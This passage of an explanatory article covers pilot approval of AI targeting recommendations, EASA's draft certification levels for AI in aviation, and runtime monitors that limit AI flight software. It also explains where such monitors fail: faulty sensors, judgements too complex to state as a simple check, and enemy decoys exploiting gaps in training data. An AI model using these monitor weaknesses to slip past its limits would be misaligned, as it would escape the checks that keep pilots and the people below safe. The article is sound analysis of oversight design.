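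Sceptics reply that a busy pilot is mostly confirming what the software has selected. The software supplies the label, the ranking and the range, and the request for approval arrives while the pilot is handling several other tasks. Even the Patriot crew that shot down the RAF Tornado accepted the computer's classification, and they did not have an aircraft to fly. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the resulting position a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little control over a system takes the blame when it fails.

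The two sides are partly describing different moments. When the unknown aircraft is 90 kilometres away, the pilot has over a minute before Archer comes into range, which is long enough to ask the radar aircraft what information it has, so pressing the button can reflect a judgement. At 45 kilometres, the pilot has about eight seconds before the enemy can fire and may press the same button by reflex.

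Designers could therefore split the approval. The pilot would confirm at long range that the aircraft is hostile, while there is still time to check, and later give a quick yes or no to the shot. If the identification changed in between, both approvals would lapse. This wouldn't help against an enemy that appears at short range, and the pilot would have to answer two requests instead of one.

Some sceptics draw the opposite conclusion, that a hurried approval is a pretence and that rested planners should set the area, time and targets before take-off. The planners would have better maps and access to lawyers, and they would not be under attack. But they would not know about the damaged aircraft with the dead radio, the case where a person in the cockpit is most useful.

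Knowing how often pilots refuse a wrong recommendation would settle much of this. Suppose the software recommends 200 shots and ten are at friendly aircraft. If pilots catch nine of the ten, one gets through, and the delay is worth the six kilometres. If they catch only one, nine get through, and the delay achieves very little except to give people someone to blame.

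## Certifying an AI cockpit assistant

If a pilot is unlikely to catch the software's wrong recommendations, those errors must be rare. In civil aviation, equipment must be certified before it can fly with passengers. For certification, the manufacturer must give an authority evidence that the equipment does its intended job in the conditions it will operate in, and that failures are rare enough given the harm they could cause.

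For a large airliner, a failure that could destroy the aircraft should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. One that could kill or badly injure a few people on board should happen less than once in ten million. Flight tests can't prove that a system meets these limits. Even for the looser limit, reaching the usual 95 percent confidence would take about 30 million hours without a failure, or some 3,400 years of non-stop flying by one aircraft. Authorities therefore judge software largely by how engineers developed it.

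### Tracing a line of code

Under DO-178C, the usual standard for civil airborne software, engineers link each requirement to the code that meets it and the tests that check it. For example, if the requirement is that a warning must sound when fuel drops below 1,000 kilograms, a programmer writes the code and a tester checks it at 1,001 and 999 kilograms. Engineers have to justify or remove any code that no requirement calls for, because it might do something nobody asked for.

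This method does not work for a neural network that finds aircraft in a camera picture. The network's code multiplies and adds millions of numbers learned from examples. Engineers can trace every line, but the same code would find cats if the network had been trained on cats. The numbers determine the behaviour, and nobody can say which requirement any one of them serves. Testing every input is also impossible, because even for pictures of 100 by 100 pixels in 256 shades of grey, the number of possibilities has more than 24,000 digits.

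The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance" to fill the gap. Its March 2024 concept paper moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the training data and tests. The applicant has to define the conditions in which the system will work, show that the training data represent them, and show that the trained model works on cases that were not in those data. A network trained on clear days over Europe would need more data before anyone could approve it for night flights over the sea.

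The 2024 guidance covers only models that stay frozen after approval, so it excludes a cockpit assistant that keeps learning a pilot's habits in flight, one of the ideas in France's Man-Machine Teaming programme. It is less clear how the guidance applies to BAE's workload software, which works better when engineers fit it to each pilot, because a squadron of 36 pilots could have 36 different frozen models.

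### Six levels and the tests between them

EASA ranks AI systems by how much authority the person keeps. The table applies EASA's tests to the patrol with the wingmen Scout and Archer.

| EASA level | Test that separates it from the level above it in the table | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Lowest level in the 2024 paper: the system only informs the pilot | It labels a contact "hostile" |
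| 1B, assistance | It helps the pilot choose what to do | It recommends sending Scout |
| 2A, cooperation | It also carries out actions, and the pilot can check every decision | It sends Scout when the pilot accepts |
| 2B, collaboration | It makes some decisions and can reassign tasks, but the pilot can step in at any action | It replaces Scout with Archer and shows the pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | A person can override it only where safety requires, after an alert | It runs the patrol and calls someone if a wingman strays |
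| 3B, non-supervised automation | Nobody oversees it | It runs the patrol alone |

EASA (2026) has since added a Level 0 for software that processes information in the background without interacting with a user or contributing to a decision.

The line between 1B and 2A is less clear than it looks in the table. EASA says in one passage that only the person acts at Level 1, but in another it allows the system some automatic actions at that level. An applicant who is unsure which level applies has to assume the higher one.

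EASA's scheme also gives each system one permanent level, set by its most independent function. The Cognitive Cockpit's assistant would therefore stay at one level, even though its contracts let a task move between six degrees of automation during a flight. This rule is sensible because it stops a manufacturer from describing a system by its least independent setting.

Engineers separately express how dangerous a failure would be as an assurance level, from A, the most demanding, to D. At first, EASA will not accept models trained on labelled examples at level A or B, and it will accept models that find patterns in unlabelled data only at level D.

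### Rules still in draft

None of this is binding yet. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, which cover Levels 1 and 2. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA still had to respond to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas, such as aircraft design and airports.

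In June 2026 EASA also released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The 2024 guidance does not cover agents that learn to fight this way in a simulator.

Manufacturers don't have to wait for the final rules, because EASA already applies its concept papers to individual products through special conditions, which are requirements written for one project. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first uses to be runway overrun warnings, followed by traffic detection, both far more limited tasks than commanding a wingman.

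Engineers also need an agreed way to meet the rules. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, formed a joint committee in 2019. The committee's planned standard for machine learning has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December. A companion report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

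### Three systems on the scale

Stanford University's assistant runs on an iPad. When something fails, it searches the manuals and checklists and returns guidance within seconds, according to FlightGlobal. The assistant is at level 1B if the guidance includes what to do, or 1A if it only finds the right page.

Stanford Report (2026) describes a trial in which 24 students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it. The researchers wanted to measure workload, decisions and how well pilots diagnosed confusing failures. They were still analysing the data when FlightGlobal reported on the trial, and they don't appear to have published results since. If pilots met the same failure twice, the order of the flights will affect the comparison, because people diagnose a fault faster the second time.

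Even at a low level, such an assistant can do harm. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tool from the same university that used a large language model to advise pilots in a simulator. The assistant in the Learjet may or may not work the same way. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of language models on aircraft emergencies, found that the models left out steps when they repeated a procedure and sometimes departed from the particular aircraft's requirements. If a model has a 99 percent chance of including each step of a 12-step checklist, it includes all 12 only about 89 percent of the time. A missing step is also hard for a busy pilot to notice.

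DLR (2025) tested a display that shows which cockpit tasks are waiting and whether the pilot or the software should do them. Nineteen airline pilots worked through four situations in a simulator, with and without the display. In one version of the display, the pilot had to agree before a task moved between pilot and software, and chose among several solutions to a problem. In the other, tasks moved automatically, and the pilot could accept or reject a single solution.

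The version that asks first is level 2A if the software then performs the task. The automatic version is level 2B because it reassigns work in real time. Both classifications assume that the software includes a learned model, because EASA's scale covers only software that does.

DLR initially found that the display can support a pilot flying an airliner alone, but gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the automatic version reduced workload or made the pilots less aware of who was doing what. A separate trial that autumn tested a digital assistant with 21 airline pilots. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* reported that the team was still evaluating the data.

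The AI agents that flew the X-62A are harder to classify because their level depends on how closely the pilot supervises them. They are at level 2B when a safety pilot is watching and ready to disconnect them at any moment. They don't qualify for 2A because the pilot can't check every decision in a dogfight. But if the pilot is managing the wider battle and checks on the agent only when an alarm sounds, the same software is at level 3A, which the 2024 guidance doesn't cover.

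Uncrewed wingmen are probably at Level 3 already. EASA's example of Level 3A is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. If a wingman continues its task when jamming cuts the link, nobody is overseeing it during that time, which is Level 3B. Since the highest level counts, the wingman would be classified as 3B even when the link works.

### Who certifies a fighter

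Of these systems, only the DLR display would need EASA's approval. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the basis of international aviation law, applies to civil aircraft and leaves military ones to their governments. The EU regulation that gives EASA its powers also excludes aircraft on military duties. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists 17 sets of rules that the agency plans to amend for AI, all of them civil.

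Governments approve their own military aircraft. The US Air Force's airworthiness authority checks designs against a military handbook of criteria. Britain has the Military Aviation Authority, Germany's armed forces have their own aviation office, and in France the DGA certifies new types. These bodies often borrow civil standards, so ED-324 could shape a fighter's software without any law requiring it.

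The ministry that wants the aircraft also decides whether it is safe, which is an obvious weakness. Britain created its Military Aviation Authority in 2010, after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An inquiry found that cuts and reorganisation had distracted the defence ministry from airworthiness. A government rushing to field uncrewed wingmen could repeat that mistake.

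### A simple guard for a complicated program

Engineers can limit what an AI does even if they can't verify it. They put a small conventional program, called a runtime monitor, between the AI and the controls. The monitor checks each command and hands control to a simple, verified backup if the aircraft is about to cross a limit. The F-16's automatic ground recovery applies the same principle to the pilot, whose commands engineers also can't predict.

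Suppose the AI may not take a fighter below 1,500 metres, and the fighter is diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres a second. The aircraft loses nearly 180 metres of height in the second the backup needs to roll it upright, and another 460 as the backup pulls up at about 5 g. The monitor therefore has to take over at about 2,140 metres. This calculation fits in a few lines that engineers can trace and test with established methods, whatever led the AI to dive.

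In principle, designers could assign the high assurance level to the monitor and a lower one to the AI. Civil designers can't rely on this yet, because EASA doesn't allow such a reduction for items inside an AI component. EASA does accept that engineers may never fully explain the AI "black box", and it asks for measures to address the remaining risk. A monitor outside the AI component seems well suited to this.

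A monitor can enforce only limits that someone can state simply and measure reliably. It can stop Archer from firing outside a permitted square or after 14:15, but it can't determine whether an aircraft inside the square is hostile, because that would take another identification system as complicated as the one it is checking. A monitor also fails when its sensors fail. If the altitude reading is 700 metres too high, the monitor in the example will act too late to keep the fighter above its floor, and over high ground the fighter could crash.

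### An opponent who looks for the gaps

Civil certification assumes that hazards, such as thunderstorms, aren't designed to defeat the system. An enemy, however, will look for the cases that a neural network's training data cover worst.

Suppose an assistant identifies 99.5 percent of ordinary aircraft correctly but only 40 percent of a new kind of decoy. If one test case in a hundred is a decoy, the assistant scores 98.9 percent. If an enemy discovers the weakness and uses decoys in half of all encounters, accuracy falls to 70 percent, even though the software hasn't changed. The original test may have represented everything known at the time. An airline can keep its aircraft out of conditions that the certificate doesn't cover, but an enemy can force those conditions on an air force.

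The natural response is to retrain the model, but each retrained model needs new evidence. If testing takes six weeks and the enemy changes tactics every month, each version is out of date by the time it's approved. Air forces could keep the monitor fixed and change only the AI it monitors, running the same tests on every version. That would limit the damage a bad update could do to the aircraft, but it wouldn't catch an update that makes the wingmen worse at fighting. The F-35's recent software shows how easily new versions break functions that used to work.

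Even so, the civil levels are useful for combat aircraft, mainly because they depend on what the person can actually do. A published level would show what Dassault means by "controlled and supervised". EASA (2026) also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and says authorities should ask whether the expected role is realistic when things go wrong, which most defence ministries do not ask in public.

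An air force can't decide how much risk to accept from the levels alone, because a civil authority doesn't have to count the aircraft that an enemy would otherwise have shot down. Suppose a missile-evasion agent crashes one aircraft in every 10,000 flights and saves one in every 1,000 combat flights. Over 10,000 combat flights, it saves ten aircraft and loses one, but over the same number of training flights it loses one and saves none. An air force could switch it on only in war, but then its pilots would first use it in combat. A monitor with a higher floor in peacetime would let them learn how the agent behaves at less risk.
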